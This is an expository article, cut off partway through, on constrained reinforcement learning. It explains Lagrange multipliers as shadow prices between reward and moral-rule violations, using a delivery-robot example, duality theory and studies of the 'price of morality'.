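# Lagrange multipliers as exchange rates between moral constraints and reward

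## Moral rules as constraints on a reward-seeking agent

Constrained optimisation is the search for the best option that respects some limit, and a Lagrange multiplier is the weight given to a breach of that limit relative to the goal. Engineers use these multipliers in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the most reward. The reward represents success at a task, such as delivering parcels. If the designers also want the agent to respect a moral rule, such as not endangering bystanders, they can count violations separately from reward, set a limit on them and use the training procedure to find the weight. The weight is expressed in units of reward per violation, so it looks like an exchange rate between success and morality, and people might be tempted to infer a system's moral outlook from it.

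### The constrained decision problem

Researchers usually model the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state and picks an action, and the state and action together determine the reward and the probability of each next state. A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in every state. The return J_R(π) is the total reward the policy earns on average, given the randomness in both the environment and the policy. The only aim of ordinary reinforcement learning is to find the policy with the highest return.

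A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, adds a second count. In the version that Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, set out, each step carries one or more costs alongside the reward, and each cost has a limit on its expected total. A single moral rule needs only one cost. In the simplest case it equals 1 when the agent breaks the rule and 0 otherwise, so the violation cost J_C(π) is the expected number of violations. Designers who think some breaches worse than others can score them higher, which makes the unit of J_C their own choice. They also choose the budget d, the highest expected violation cost they will allow. The problem is then:

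maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

The budget limits an average, so a policy allowed half a violation per trip may still commit two on one trip if enough other trips have none. Kushwaha and colleagues contrast this with instantaneous constraints, which must hold at every step, such as the maximum torque a robot arm can bear. Engineers often enforce those with an external filter, and a moral prohibition can be handled the same way. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, describes a robot that carries a package over a narrow bridge, where a collision can push a person into dangerous water. She proposes enforcing the ban on pushing people off with a "shield", which blocks forbidden actions outright, and having the robot learn the duty to rescue a drowning person as a separate task. A shield has no budget or multiplier,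 but the two approaches nearly coincide when the budget d is zero, since a cost that is never negative can average zero only if the agent practically never incurs it.

### A robot with three routes

A very small CMDP can illustrate most of the later arguments. A delivery robot repeats the same trip, choosing one of three routes each time. The moral rule might be that the robot must not force pedestrians out of its way, and each time it does so counts as one violation.

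| Route | Reward per trip | Violations per trip |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 16 | 1 |
| C | 19 | 2 |

The budget is 0.5 violations per trip on average. The robot may randomise, so a policy consists of three probabilities, p_A, p_B and p_C, that add up to 1. On average, a policy earns a return of 10p_A + 16p_B + 19p_C and commits p_B + 2p_C violations per trip. Only route A can be taken on every trip without exceeding the budget.

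When a constraint limits an average, allowing the agent to randomise can increase its reward. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post on the theory, gives an example with two states, left and right, and two reward scales. The agent maximises the first scale and must keep the average on the second from falling below zero. On the right it can only stay put, which earns 1 on both scales. On the left it can stay, which earns 0 on both, or move right, which earns 1 on the first scale and −1 on the second. Suppose that only the first step counts and that the agent starts on the left three times in four. If it always moves when on the left, the second scale averages −0.5, which violates the constraint. If it never moves, it meets the constraint and averages 0.25 on the first scale. If it moves one time in three, the second scale averages exactly zero and the first averages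 0.5, twice the reward of the best deterministic policy that meets the constraint.

The post also acknowledges that it is hard to get randomisation accepted in practice, because it raises questions of accountability and explanation. Those questions are more serious when chance decides whether a robot breaks a moral rule on a given trip. Avoiding randomisation is also difficult, because in a general CMDP even checking whether any deterministic policy meets the limits is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

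### A fixed penalty or a limit

Designers can build a rule into training in two ways. They can choose a penalty c for each violation and train the agent to maximise J_R − cJ_C, which is ordinary reinforcement learning with an altered reward. Or they can choose the budget d and let the training procedure find the penalty.

*Safety Gym* (2019), OpenAI's announcement of a set of test environments, compares fixed penalties with constraints using the example of a self-driving car. The car earns money for every completed trip and pays a fine for every collision. If the fine is fixed, high enough pay per trip makes reckless driving worthwhile. With a constraint, the designer picks an acceptable collision rate, and the training procedure raises the fine until the car meets that rate.

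*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, gives two reasons to prefer a limit to a penalty. First, nobody can work out before training which penalty corresponds to a desired level of safety. Too small a penalty produces unsafe behaviour, and too large a one may leave the agent unable to learn the task. Second, even a penalty that eventually leads to a safe policy doesn't guarantee acceptable behaviour during training. Ubisoft's *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* describes the same guesswork outside safety, using the example of an agent that should get around without jumping too much. The designer has to guess how large the penalty for a jump should be, and the number of penalty combinations to try grows exponentially with the number of behaviours to discourage.

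Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, show how much guesswork choosing a penalty can take in supervised learning, where a model learns from examples and takes no actions. For a network that had to set at least half of its parameters to zero, a systematic search for the right penalty took seven full training runs. They also tested a classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed penalties spanning six orders of magnitude, and none landed within a percentage point of the target. When they let the penalty adjust itself and used the same 20 values to set the speed of adjustment, 15 landed within that range. The self-adjusting penalty reached 84% accuracy at the target, while the nearest fixed penalty exceeded the requirement by a wide margin and reached only 74%. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found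 a fixed penalty that worked, so this result is about the effort of looking for one.

For some problems, no fixed penalty produces the correct answer. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of minimising cos x for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below some level between 0 and 1. The correct answer lies strictly inside the interval, but minimising cos x + c·sin x, where c is the penalty, always leads to one of the two ends. If c is below 1, the result is x = π/2, which ignores the limit, and if c is above 1, it is x = 0, which obeys the limit far more strictly than necessary.

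Their argument about accountability matters more for a moral rule than any of the preceding points. A budget is a public claim about the system that others can check and dispute, and loosening it visibly changes the requirement. Lowering a penalty also loosens the requirement, but it can pass for routine tuning. In their example, a language model is supposed to produce no unsafe responses but ends up producing a few in exchange for slightly more helpful answers, and nobody wrote down that trade.

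Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that constraints have drawbacks. A penalty suits a soft preference better, because a threshold can draw a sharper line between acceptable and unacceptable than the subject warrants. A system that meets its limit in training may also break it in use, though penalties do not prevent that either. Ray and colleagues address a more basic objection, that a badly written violation cost produces a badly behaved agent, so constraints only shift the problem of specifying what people want. They conjecture that separating the "do"s from the "don't"s should still help, since a rule against striking people is relevant whatever a robot is building. But if the violation count does not measure what matters morally, choosing between c and d will not fix it.

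### The Lagrangian and its update rule

The standard way to find the penalty starts from a single expression, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

The multiplier λ is zero or positive. The bracket, J_C − d, is the amount by which the policy's cost exceeds the limit d, and it is negative when the cost is below the limit. For any fixed λ, the term λd is the same for every policy, so the policy that maximises L is the one that maximises J_R − λJ_C. At each step the agent receives its reward minus λ times its cost, so within one training step the multiplier works exactly like a fixed penalty.

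The limit comes back in through a min-max problem:

maximise over π the minimum over λ ≥ 0 of L(π, λ)

If a policy stays within its budget, its bracket is zero or negative, so a positive λ cannot lower L. The minimum over λ is then the return J_R, reached at λ = 0 (or at any λ if the policy uses exactly its budget). If a policy exceeds its budget, the bracket is positive and increasing λ lowers L without limit. Maximising over policies therefore rules out every policy that exceeds the budget and picks the one with the highest return among the rest, which solves the original problem. In practice, engineers reverse the order by looking for the best policy at a given λ and then adjusting λ. Kushwaha and colleagues note that this gives the same optimum under certain conditions, although reaching it may require a mixture of policies.

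The adjustment follows a one-line rule, dual ascent:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

Here η is a small positive step size, and J_C is the violation cost of the current policy, which engineers estimate from recent behaviour. Suppose λ is 4, η is 0.5 and the delivery robot takes route B on every trip. It commits one violation per trip, which exceeds the budget of 0.5 by 0.5. Multiplying this excess by η gives 0.25, so λ rises to 4.25. After the penalty, route B is now worth 11.75 to the robot instead of 16 − 4 = 12, while route A is still worth 10. The training procedure then improves the policy a little under the new penalty, measures violations again and repeats the update. If the robot had taken route A on every trip, it would have been 0.5 under budget and λ would have dropped to 3.75. The max(0, ·) keeps λ from becoming negative, which would give the robot a bonus for each violation.

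The word "ascent" comes from the opposite convention, in which engineers minimise a loss and update the multiplier by gradient ascent. Ramirez and colleagues point out that a fixed penalty is the special case η = 0, in which λ stays at its starting value. They also note that engineers usually start λ at zero to avoid assuming a trade-off in advance.

The rule does not include reward, which affects λ only indirectly, through how readily the policy reduces violations as the penalty rises. It also contains no estimate of how bad a violation is beyond the score and budget that the designers set.

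### From factory planning to safe reinforcement learning

Multipliers of this kind were used in economics long before they were used to train robots. At the end of the 1930s, the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich studied how to combine a factory's resources to maximise production. He invented the technique now called linear programming, whose calculations also yield shadow prices (Bentzel, *Award ceremony speech*, 1975). Kantorovich called these "resolving multipliers" in 1939 and, according to Koopmans (1975) in *Concepts of Optimality and Their Uses*, already interpreted them as rates of substitution between different inputs or outputs. His work remained unknown in the West until the late 1950s or early 1960s. By then Tjalling Koopmans, who shared the 1975 Nobel prize in economics with him, had reached similar results while working on how to route empty ships during the war, and George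 Dantzig and others had developed the general method for the United States Air Force's scheduling problems.

Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* brought multipliers and step-by-step decisions together in a systematic theory. It has chapters on the Lagrangian approach and on linear programs for constrained Markov decision processes (CMDPs), and one of its worked applications is the control of traffic through a queue. The typical goals were to keep delays and losses down and throughput up, and moral rules were not the subject.

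Safe reinforcement learning, the field that studies how to train agents without unacceptable accidents, later adopted the formalism. Ray and colleagues proposed in 2019 to make constrained reinforcement learning the field's main framework, and tested several methods on 18 simulated tasks in which robots had to avoid hazards. They added a multiplier to PPO, a common training algorithm, and compared the result with plain PPO, which ignored the hazards. With the multiplier, violations above the budget fell to under 3% of plain PPO's level, and the return fell to 24%. A rival method, Constrained Policy Optimization, kept 78% of the return but left 59% of the excess violations in place. Roy, Girgis and colleagues have since argued for using the same approach to specify behaviour in general, not only for safety. PPO with a multiplier remains a standard baseline. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark, includes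 it and a refined version, and counts a policy as safe if its cost per episode stays below 25.

Kushwaha and colleagues remark in passing that one can interpret λ as the "price" of violating a constraint. This leaves open what the price measures and when it is a true rate of exchange between return and violations. The multiplier often oscillates during training instead of settling, so the value in a training log may not describe the finished agent. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller from engineering to reduce these oscillations. Even a steady multiplier may have no moral meaning. Dargasz observes that building ethics into an agent through numerical rewards fits most naturally with consequentialism, the view that only outcomes make an action right or wrong. A person who holds that some acts are simply forbidden may deny that the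 rule against them has a price.

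## Why the multiplier is a shadow price

Let V(d) be the best return the agent can achieve when its expected violation cost may be at most d, for any budget d the designers might choose. The graph of V is a frontier whose slope is the extra return per unit of extra budget. Economists call such a slope a shadow price because it puts a value on something that nobody buys or sells. The optimal multiplier λ* equals this slope at the budget the designers chose.

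### The delivery robot's frontier

We can solve the example of the robot with three routes by hand. If the budget is zero, the robot must take route A on every trip, so V(0) = 10. Switching a trip from A to B adds 6 to the reward and one violation. Switching a trip from B to C adds another 3 and one more violation. Switching straight from A to C adds 9 for two violations, or 4.5 per violation, which is less than the 6 gained by switching from A to B. As the budget grows, the robot should therefore switch trips from A to B until it always takes B, and only then start switching to C.

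| Budget d | Best policy | V(d) | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | mix of A and B | 10 + 6d | 6 |
| 1 to 2 | mix of B and C | 13 + 3d | 3 |
| above 2 | C on every trip | 19 | 0 |

At the actual budget of 0.5, the best policy takes A and B equally often and earns 13. A robot that took C on a quarter of its trips and A on the rest would also average 0.5 violations, but it would earn only 12.25. If the designers loosened the budget to 0.6, the robot could move one more trip in ten from A to B and earn 13.6, so the slope at this point is 6.

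### Why the slope never rises

The robot's frontier gets flatter as the budget grows. This shape is called concave, and every CMDP's frontier has it as long as the agent may use any randomised policy. This isn't obvious, because the return is usually not a simple function of the policy's probabilities. Suppose a robot earns 1 if it turns left at two junctions in a row, and any right turn ends the trip with nothing. A policy that always turns left earns 1, and one that never does earns 0. Averaging their probabilities gives a policy that turns left half the time at each junction. Its expected return is a quarter, which is less than the average of the two policies' returns, a half.

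The way around this is to describe a policy by how often it visits each state and takes each action there. Papers in this field usually discount later steps by a factor γ between 0 and 1, which keeps infinite totals finite. The visit frequency, or occupancy measure, is then:

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) × the sum over t of γᵗ × P(state s and action a at step t)

The factor 1 − γ makes the frequencies ρ(s, a) add up to 1. If r(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s, the return is the sum of ρ(s, a)·r(s, a) over all states and actions, divided by 1 − γ. The violation cost has the same form, with cost in place of reward. Both are linear in ρ, so averaging two sets of frequencies also averages their returns and their violation costs.

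Csaba Szepesvári shows in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* that the averaged frequencies belong to a real policy. A set of nonnegative numbers is a possible set of visit frequencies exactly when it satisfies one balance equation for each state. The equation requires the frequency of being in a state to equal the share of starts there plus the discounted arrivals. These equations are linear, so an average of two solutions is also a solution. Dividing ρ(s, a) by the total frequency of state s gives the probability that the policy takes action a in s. With the two junctions, averaging the frequencies gives a robot that turns left half the time at the first junction and always at the second, and it earns a half, as it should.

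Averaging the visit frequencies of the best policies for two budgets, d₁ and d₂, gives a policy that stays within the average of the two budgets and earns the average of V(d₁) and V(d₂). The best policy at the average budget earns at least as much, so the frontier is concave. It never falls below a straight line between two of its points, and each further unit of budget adds no more return than the one before it.

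### The duality gap

For any λ ≥ 0, let g(λ) be the highest value of the Lagrangian J_R − λ(J_C − d) over all policies. Each g(λ) is an upper bound on the frontier value V(d), because the best policy within the budget earns V(d) and the Lagrangian adds λ times any budget that policy leaves unused. The lowest of these bounds is the most informative, and the difference between it and V(d) is the duality gap.

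For the robot at d = 0.5, a policy's Lagrangian value is a weighted average over routes, so g(λ) is simply the value of the best route:

| λ | Route A: 10 + 0.5λ | Route B: 16 − 0.5λ | Route C: 19 − 1.5λ | g(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 16 | 19 | 19 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 14.5 | 14.5 | 14.5 |
| 4 | 12 | 14 | 13 | 14 |
| 6 | 13 | 13 | 10 | 13 |
| 8 | 14 | 12 | 7 | 14 |

The lowest bound is 13, at λ = 6. It equals V(0.5), so the gap is zero and λ* = 6.

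Boyd and Vandenberghe's *Convex Optimization* uses a picture to explain why concavity closes the duality gap. Adapted to maximisation, the picture plots each policy as a point, with its cost on the horizontal axis and its return on the vertical. A line of slope λ is lowered until it touches the points, and g(λ) is the line's height at cost d. If the frontier is concave, some line touches it at d, and its height there is V(d). If the frontier had a dent at d, every line would touch the frontier elsewhere and pass above V(d).

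Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that the gap is zero for constrained reinforcement learning in general, using the concavity argument above. They need three assumptions:

- Rewards and costs are bounded.
- The agent may use any randomised policy.
- At least one policy stays strictly below the budget, which is known as Slater's condition.

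The robot meets Slater's condition because route A has zero violations, fewer than the budget of 0.5. The condition rules out a frontier so steep at d that its only supporting line is vertical, in which case no finite λ would work.

A budget of zero, the natural choice for an absolute prohibition, fails Slater's condition because no policy can commit fewer than zero violations. Boyd and Vandenberghe give a weaker form of the condition that covers this case when there are finitely many states and actions. The problem is then a linear program, whose constraints need not hold with strict inequality, so the duality gap is still zero as long as some policy complies fully. For the robot at d = 0, any λ of 6 or more closes the gap.

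Paternain and colleagues also tested the result on a small simulated grid. The agent could reach its goal over a short, unsafe bridge or take a longer route over a safe one, and it had to avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability. The gap effectively vanished during training when they computed the best policy exactly for each λ. It shrank more slowly and settled near zero when they instead took a single step of policy improvement, as practical methods do. Policies with a limited form, such as small neural networks, can also leave a gap.

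The argument also depends on the agent facing one fixed environment, so that each policy has one set of visit frequencies. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) studies agents that must do well in the worst of several possible environments, and gives an example with a positive duality gap. The gap disappears when the range of possible transition probabilities narrows to a single value.

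### From a zero gap to the slope

Suppose the gap is zero at budget d, and let the budget change to d′. The old multiplier λ* still supplies an upper bound at the new budget:

V(d′) ≤ the maximum over π of J_R − λ*(J_C − d′)

The expression on the right differs from the old Lagrangian only by the constant λ*(d′ − d), which does not affect the choice of policy. Its maximum is therefore g(λ*) + λ*(d′ − d). Since the gap is zero, g(λ*) equals V(d), which gives:

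V(d′) ≤ V(d) + λ*(d′ − d)

Now move V(d) to the left and divide by d′ − d. If the new budget is looser, the average gain per unit of extra budget is at most λ*. If it is tighter, d′ − d is negative and dividing by it reverses the inequality, so the average loss per unit of lost budget is at least λ*. If V has a single well-defined slope at d, both averages approach it as d′ approaches d, and the slope can only be λ*:

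V′(d) = λ*

Economists know this as an instance of the envelope theorem. When the budget d changes slightly, the best policy and the best multiplier change too, but because both were already optimal, their changes have no first-order effect on the Lagrangian. That leaves only the direct effect of d, which enters through the term λd, so the slope is λ. Szepesvári notes in his post that Vivek Borkar, a pioneer of learning with multipliers in CMDPs, used the same theorem to argue that the multipliers converge to their optimal values.

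Recent textbooks and surveys state the result similarly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) calls the optimal multiplier a shadow price and says it is interpreted this way in constrained reinforcement learning. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Lee, 2026) says that in convex problems the multipliers measure the value of relaxing constraints. Both describe the multiplier at the optimum. The derivation does not give this meaning to the value of λ partway through training.

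The inequality holds for budget changes of any size, even where V has no single slope. At d = 0.5 the robot's multiplier is 6, so loosening the budget to 2 can raise the return to at most 13 + 6 × 1.5 = 22. The return actually rises to 19, because the second violation per trip adds only 3. When the budget is tightened, the inequality gives a minimum loss. At a budget of 1.5 the robot earns 17.5 and the multiplier is 3, so cutting the budget to 0.5 must lower the return by at least 3. The actual drop is 4.5.

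The shadow price therefore tends to overstate the benefit of a large loosening and understate the harm of a large tightening. Boyd and Vandenberghe conclude that a large λ* means tightening the constraint will greatly reduce reward, and a small one means loosening it will not increase reward much. The converses don't follow, so tightening a rule with a small multiplier may still greatly reduce reward.

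### Budgets that do not bind

Suppose the designers allow the robot three violations per trip. It takes route C every time, commits two, and has no use for the third. Loosening the budget further would bring nothing, so the price is zero. The general rule is called complementary slackness:

λ*(J_C(π*) − d) = 0

Here π* is the best policy within the budget. Its Lagrangian value at λ* is V(d) plus λ* times the unused budget. By the bound from the duality gap, this value cannot exceed g(λ*), which equals V(d). The added term must therefore be zero, so either π* uses the whole budget or the price λ* is zero.

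*Optimal Policy Learning under Budget and Coverage Constraints* (2026) gives an example outside robotics. A programme decides whom to treat, subject to a spending limit and a minimum number of people treated. It should treat a person when the benefit to that person plus the price of coverage exceeds the person's cost times the price of the budget. Suppose treating someone has a benefit of 5 and a cost of 2, and the price of the budget is 3. The benefit is less than 2 × 3 = 6, so the programme should turn the person away. If the minimum is hard to meet and coverage has a price of 2, the benefit plus the price of coverage is 7, so the programme should treat them. When the programme would exceed the minimum anyway, the price of coverage is zero and the minimum does not affect the decision.

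A policy can also use its entire budget at a price of zero. Lee sets the exercise of minimising x² when x cannot be negative. The answer is x = 0, right at the limit, but the multiplier is zero because the answer would be the same without the limit. A robot whose highest-return behaviour happened to use exactly its budget would also face a price of zero. The price depends on whether the constraint binds, meaning that it lowers the best achievable return.

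### Indifference at the optimal price

At λ = 6, a trip on route A scores 10 after the penalty, a trip on route B scores 16 − 6 = 10, and a trip on route C scores 19 − 12 = 7. Every mixture of A and B also scores 10, so policies ranging from no violations to one on every trip are all optimal at this λ. Only the equal mixture both stays within the budget and earns an average reward of 13 before the penalty.

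Changing the price slightly does not help. Just above 6 the robot should always take A, and just below 6 it should always take B, the same jump as in the cosine example. No fixed price makes half a violation per trip the single best choice, so the limit has to determine the mixture. By complementary slackness, an optimal policy for the constrained problem must meet the limit exactly if the price is positive, and only the equal mixture does.

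Szepesvári uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that the right multipliers turn a constrained problem into an ordinary one. He argues that once λ is fixed, the agent faces an ordinary decision problem with a single reward, and any such problem has an optimal policy that never randomises. A constrained problem, however, may have only randomised solutions. Such a solution is still optimal at λ*, but so are infinitely many other policies. He compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays all three moves equally often, every strategy does equally well, but only playing them equally often leaves the opponent nothing to exploit. Similarly, always taking route B is optimal when λ is 6, but it exceeds the budget, so dual ascent would then raise λ.

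Little randomisation is needed. Szepesvári cites a result from Altman's book that, with n constraints and finitely many states, some optimal policy randomises in at most n states. With a single moral rule, the agent may need to randomise in only one state, where λ* makes it indifferent between the actions it randomises over.

In a different example, behaviour cannot be inferred from the price at all. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that must spend at least a third of its time at each of two posts and should otherwise be at a base. From the base it has to go to one of the posts. From a post it can stay or return to base. The best policy always chooses between its two options with equal probability, and so spends a third of its time in each place. The requirements can be replaced with fixed rewards of λ₁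 and λ₂ for time at the posts, alongside a reward of 1 for time at the base. If λ₁ and λ₂ are both below 1, the agent returns to base whenever it can. If the larger one is above 1, the agent stays at that post forever. The required policy is optimal only when both equal 1, but every other policy is then optimal too.

The four researchers behind this example had also proved the zero gap two years earlier. In 2019 they described the constrained problem and the problem with fixed weights as equivalent, but in 2021 they wrote that the two are not. The 2019 statement holds for the best achievable value, which λ* recovers exactly, while the 2021 statement concerns the policies that achieve it. The difference disappears when only one policy is optimal at λ*, as Calvo-Fullana and colleagues acknowledge. The delivery robot is such a case if its budget is exactly 1, because any fixed price strictly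 between 3 and 6 then makes route B the only best choice, and B uses the budget exactly.

These examples bear on Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, the claim that maximising the expected total of a single reward signal can express everything people mean by goals and purposes. Szepesvári concludes that the hypothesis is limiting for problems with constraints on expected totals. In *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021), Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues similarly conclude that no reward that depends only on the current state and action can express a wider class of problems that includes CMDPs. Bowling, Martin and colleagues, in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, later set out to specify exactly what conditions a goal must satisfy for the hypothesis to hold.

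The limitation applies to rewards defined on the original states and actions. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues get around it by adding the multiplier to the state and continuing to update it while the agent operates. Without a method like this, copying λ* into another system's reward function does not copy the rule. A second delivery robot given a fixed penalty of 6 per violation could force a pedestrian aside on every trip and still maximize its reward.

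### Several rules at once

An agent with several rules has one budget and one multiplier for each:

L = J_R − λ₁(J_C1 − d₁) − λ₂(J_C2 − d₂) − …

The same derivation applies to each budget separately. If V has a well-defined slope in each budget, each λᵢ* is the rate at which the best return rises when the designers loosen dᵢ and keep the other budgets fixed.

The ratio of two multipliers is the exchange rate between their constraints. Suppose the delivery robot must also avoid blocking wheelchair ramps, and at the optimum the multipliers are λ₁ = 6 for forcing pedestrians aside and λ₂ = 2 for blocking ramps. Loosening the first budget by 0.1 raises the return by about 0.6, which roughly cancels the loss from tightening the second by 0.3. At the margin, allowing one more pedestrian to be forced aside therefore affects the return as much as allowing three more blocked ramps. In general, a small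 increase δ in the first budget offsets the loss of return from cutting the second by (λ₁/λ₂)δ.

Unlike the individual prices, this ratio doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards. If the designers multiply every reward by 100, each λ* also grows by a factor of 100, but the ratio stays at 3. It still depends on how they count violations. If they scored each blocked ramp as two violations and doubled the ramp budget to match, the price per violation would halve and the ratio would become 6, although the robot's behaviour would not change. Changing either budget can also shift the ratio. The ratio comes from the routes available, the rewards on them and the two budgets, so nobody needs to have judged that one pedestrian matters as much as three ramps.

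Engineers already use several prices at once, so far mostly for computing resources. In *CLAUSE*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2025) train a system to answer questions using evidence it gathers from a database of linked facts. It has separate budgets for changes to its working set of facts, for steps taken and for the amount of text selected. They call the three multipliers prices and use the envelope theorem to identify each with the marginal value of its budget. A user can run the trained system with either hard budgets or fixed prices. The system changes its working set only if the estimated benefit exceeds the price of the change, and under hard budgets it must also have budget left. This budget check guarantees a limit on use, which a price alone cannot do.

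Comparing multipliers also requires knowing how the training code applies them. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) trains one agent to work under many budgets, with a separate multiplier for overspending each one. Each training episode uses a budget drawn at random, and the method divides that budget's multiplier by the probability of drawing it, so that frequently drawn budgets don't count for more. With eight equally likely budgets, a multiplier of 0.5 becomes a penalty of 4 for an overspent episode. If two budgets have different probabilities, the ratio between their penalties also differs from the ratio between their multipliers.

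## Marginal price, total cost and penalty weight compared

The shadow price is the reward an agent gains when a rule is loosened slightly. Someone who asks about the "cost" of a moral rule may instead mean, for example, the total reward the agent loses by following it, or the penalty needed to stop the agent from breaking it. These quantities can differ severalfold for the same agent, and they are easy to confuse because most are measured in reward per violation.

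### Four numbers for one robot

Suppose the designers of the delivery robot cut its budget to zero. The robot must then take route A on every trip and earns 10. Without the rule it would take route C, earn 19 and commit two violations per trip.

| Quantity | Value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss | 19 − 10 = 9 | How much reward per trip does full compliance cost? |
| Average loss | 9 ÷ 2 = 4.5 | How much does it cost per violation avoided? |
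| Marginal price | 6 | How much reward per violation would a slightly looser budget bring? |
| Sufficient penalty | anything above 6 | What fixed penalty makes full compliance the only best policy? |

A company deciding whether to run the robot under this rule needs to know the total loss. Multiplying the marginal price by the two violations avoided gives 12, which overstates that loss by a third.

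The average loss can mislead in the other direction. Suppose the company could pay a steward 5 per pedestrian to clear the way, so that the robot forces nobody aside. With a steward, route B brings 16 − 5 = 11, which is more than route A's 10, even though the steward looks too expensive compared with the average loss of 4.5 per violation. Paying the steward is worthwhile for the first violation, which brings 6, but not for the second, which brings only 3.

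The total loss is the sum of the marginal prices along the way. Giving up the second violation costs 3, and giving up the first costs another 6. If d₀ is the number of violations the agent would commit without any rule, then in general:

V(d₀) − V(d) = the integral of λ*(b) over budgets b from d to d₀

Since the frontier is concave, the price rises as the budget tightens. The average loss therefore lies between the prices at the two ends, but it does not determine either of them. If route B earned 18 instead of 16, the total loss would still be 9 and the average 4.5, but the marginal price at zero would be 8. If route B earned 14.5 or less, that price would be 4.5.

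A penalty is sufficient for full compliance if it exceeds the extra return per violation of every policy that breaks the rule, measured against the fully compliant policy. This ratio is 6 ÷ 1 = 6 for route B and 9 ÷ 2 = 4.5 for route C, so the penalty must exceed the larger ratio, 6, which equals the marginal price at a zero budget. Any penalty above 6 produces the same behaviour, so a robot with a penalty of 600 acts exactly like one with a penalty of 6.1. The marginal price at a looser budget is too small to secure full compliance. At a budget of 1.5 it is 3, and a robot penalised 3 per violation never takes route A.

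### The price of morality

Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2020), in *An Integrated Approach to Moral Autonomous Systems*, gave the total loss a formal definition and called it the price of morality. Their systems have a task and a moral principle, which classifies every policy as moral or immoral. Let V_moral(s) be the expected return from state s under the best moral policy, and V_amoral(s) the expected return under the best policy of any kind. The price of morality is:

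ψ = the maximum over states s of |V_moral(s) − V_amoral(s)|

The delivery robot has only one state, and its price is 9. With many states, ψ is the loss in the worst state, whereas J_R averages over the agent's possible starting states. A car that loses two minutes on most trips and twenty from one awkward address has a price of twenty minutes. If no policy satisfies the principle, there is no best moral policy and the price is undefined. In the first demonstration, a robot crossing a simulated library had to keep quiet and keep its distance from people. It took a longer path, at a price of 12.7, or 15.2%.

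The same researchers then measured the price for a simulated self-driving car in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* (2021). The car had to cross a city as quickly as possible on streets, county roads and highways. On each road it met heavy pedestrian traffic with a probability of 20%, and it could drive at the speed limit, 10 mph below it or 10 mph above it. Three simplified ethical theories supplied the principles:

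- Divine command theory forbids certain states outright. Speeding counts as hazardous, and driving at the limit in heavy pedestrian traffic counts as inconsiderate.
- Prima facie duties theory allows the car to neglect its duties as long as the expected total of penalties stays within a tolerance. This is a constrained Markov decision process with a budget.
- Virtue ethics allows only actions that a moral exemplar has demonstrated.

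The table gives the price as a percentage of the value of the best amoral policy.

| Principle | Trip 1 | Trip 2 | Trip 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing hazardous | 14.55 | 15.33 | 20.12 |
| Nothing hazardous or inconsiderate | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| Duties, tolerance 3 | 16.07 | 16.52 | 24.30 |
| Duties, tolerance 6 | 11.96 | 11.80 | 21.37 |
| Duties, tolerance 9 | 7.91 | 7.15 | 18.87 |
| Cautious exemplars | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
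| Cautious exemplars who avoid highways and crowded places | 40.89 | 94.43 | 30.28 |

Two rows are identical although they come from different theories. Under both principles, the car may drive no faster than the speed limit in light traffic and must stay below it in heavy traffic, so it loses the same amount of time. The time lost depends at least as much on the map as on the theory. Avoiding highways, the school and the college adds 72 percentage points to the time lost on the second trip and about 2 on the third.

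The rows for duties also show that total loss and marginal price can rank cases in opposite orders. At a tolerance of 3, the third trip has the highest price of morality, 24.3%. Yet raising the tolerance to 6 recovers only 2.9 points on that trip, compared with 4.1 on the first and 4.7 on the second. Raising it again to 9 recovers slightly less than the first increase did on all three trips, as expected from a concave frontier.

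Svegliato and colleagues also compared penalties with constraints in a small user study. Seven experts in planning and robotics had to make the car commit at most one minor violation per trip on average and never speed in heavy pedestrian traffic. When they stated this as a constraint, every resulting policy was optimal and committed exactly one violation. When they adjusted the reward function instead, most of the policies were either fast with too many violations or slower than necessary with fewer than allowed. Adjusting the reward function took 45 minutes on average, compared with 24 for stating the constraint.

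### Penalties large enough for full compliance

The experts in that study had to find their penalties by hand. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2021) shows how to compute one that is guaranteed to work. The agent receives a task reward R₀, a negative reward R_N for breaking norms and a positive reward R_E for praiseworthy acts. A policy is ethical if it earns the highest achievable totals of both R_N and R_E. The aim is an ethical weight w for which every policy that maximises the total of R₀ + w(R_N + R_E) is ethical and has the highest task return among ethical policies.

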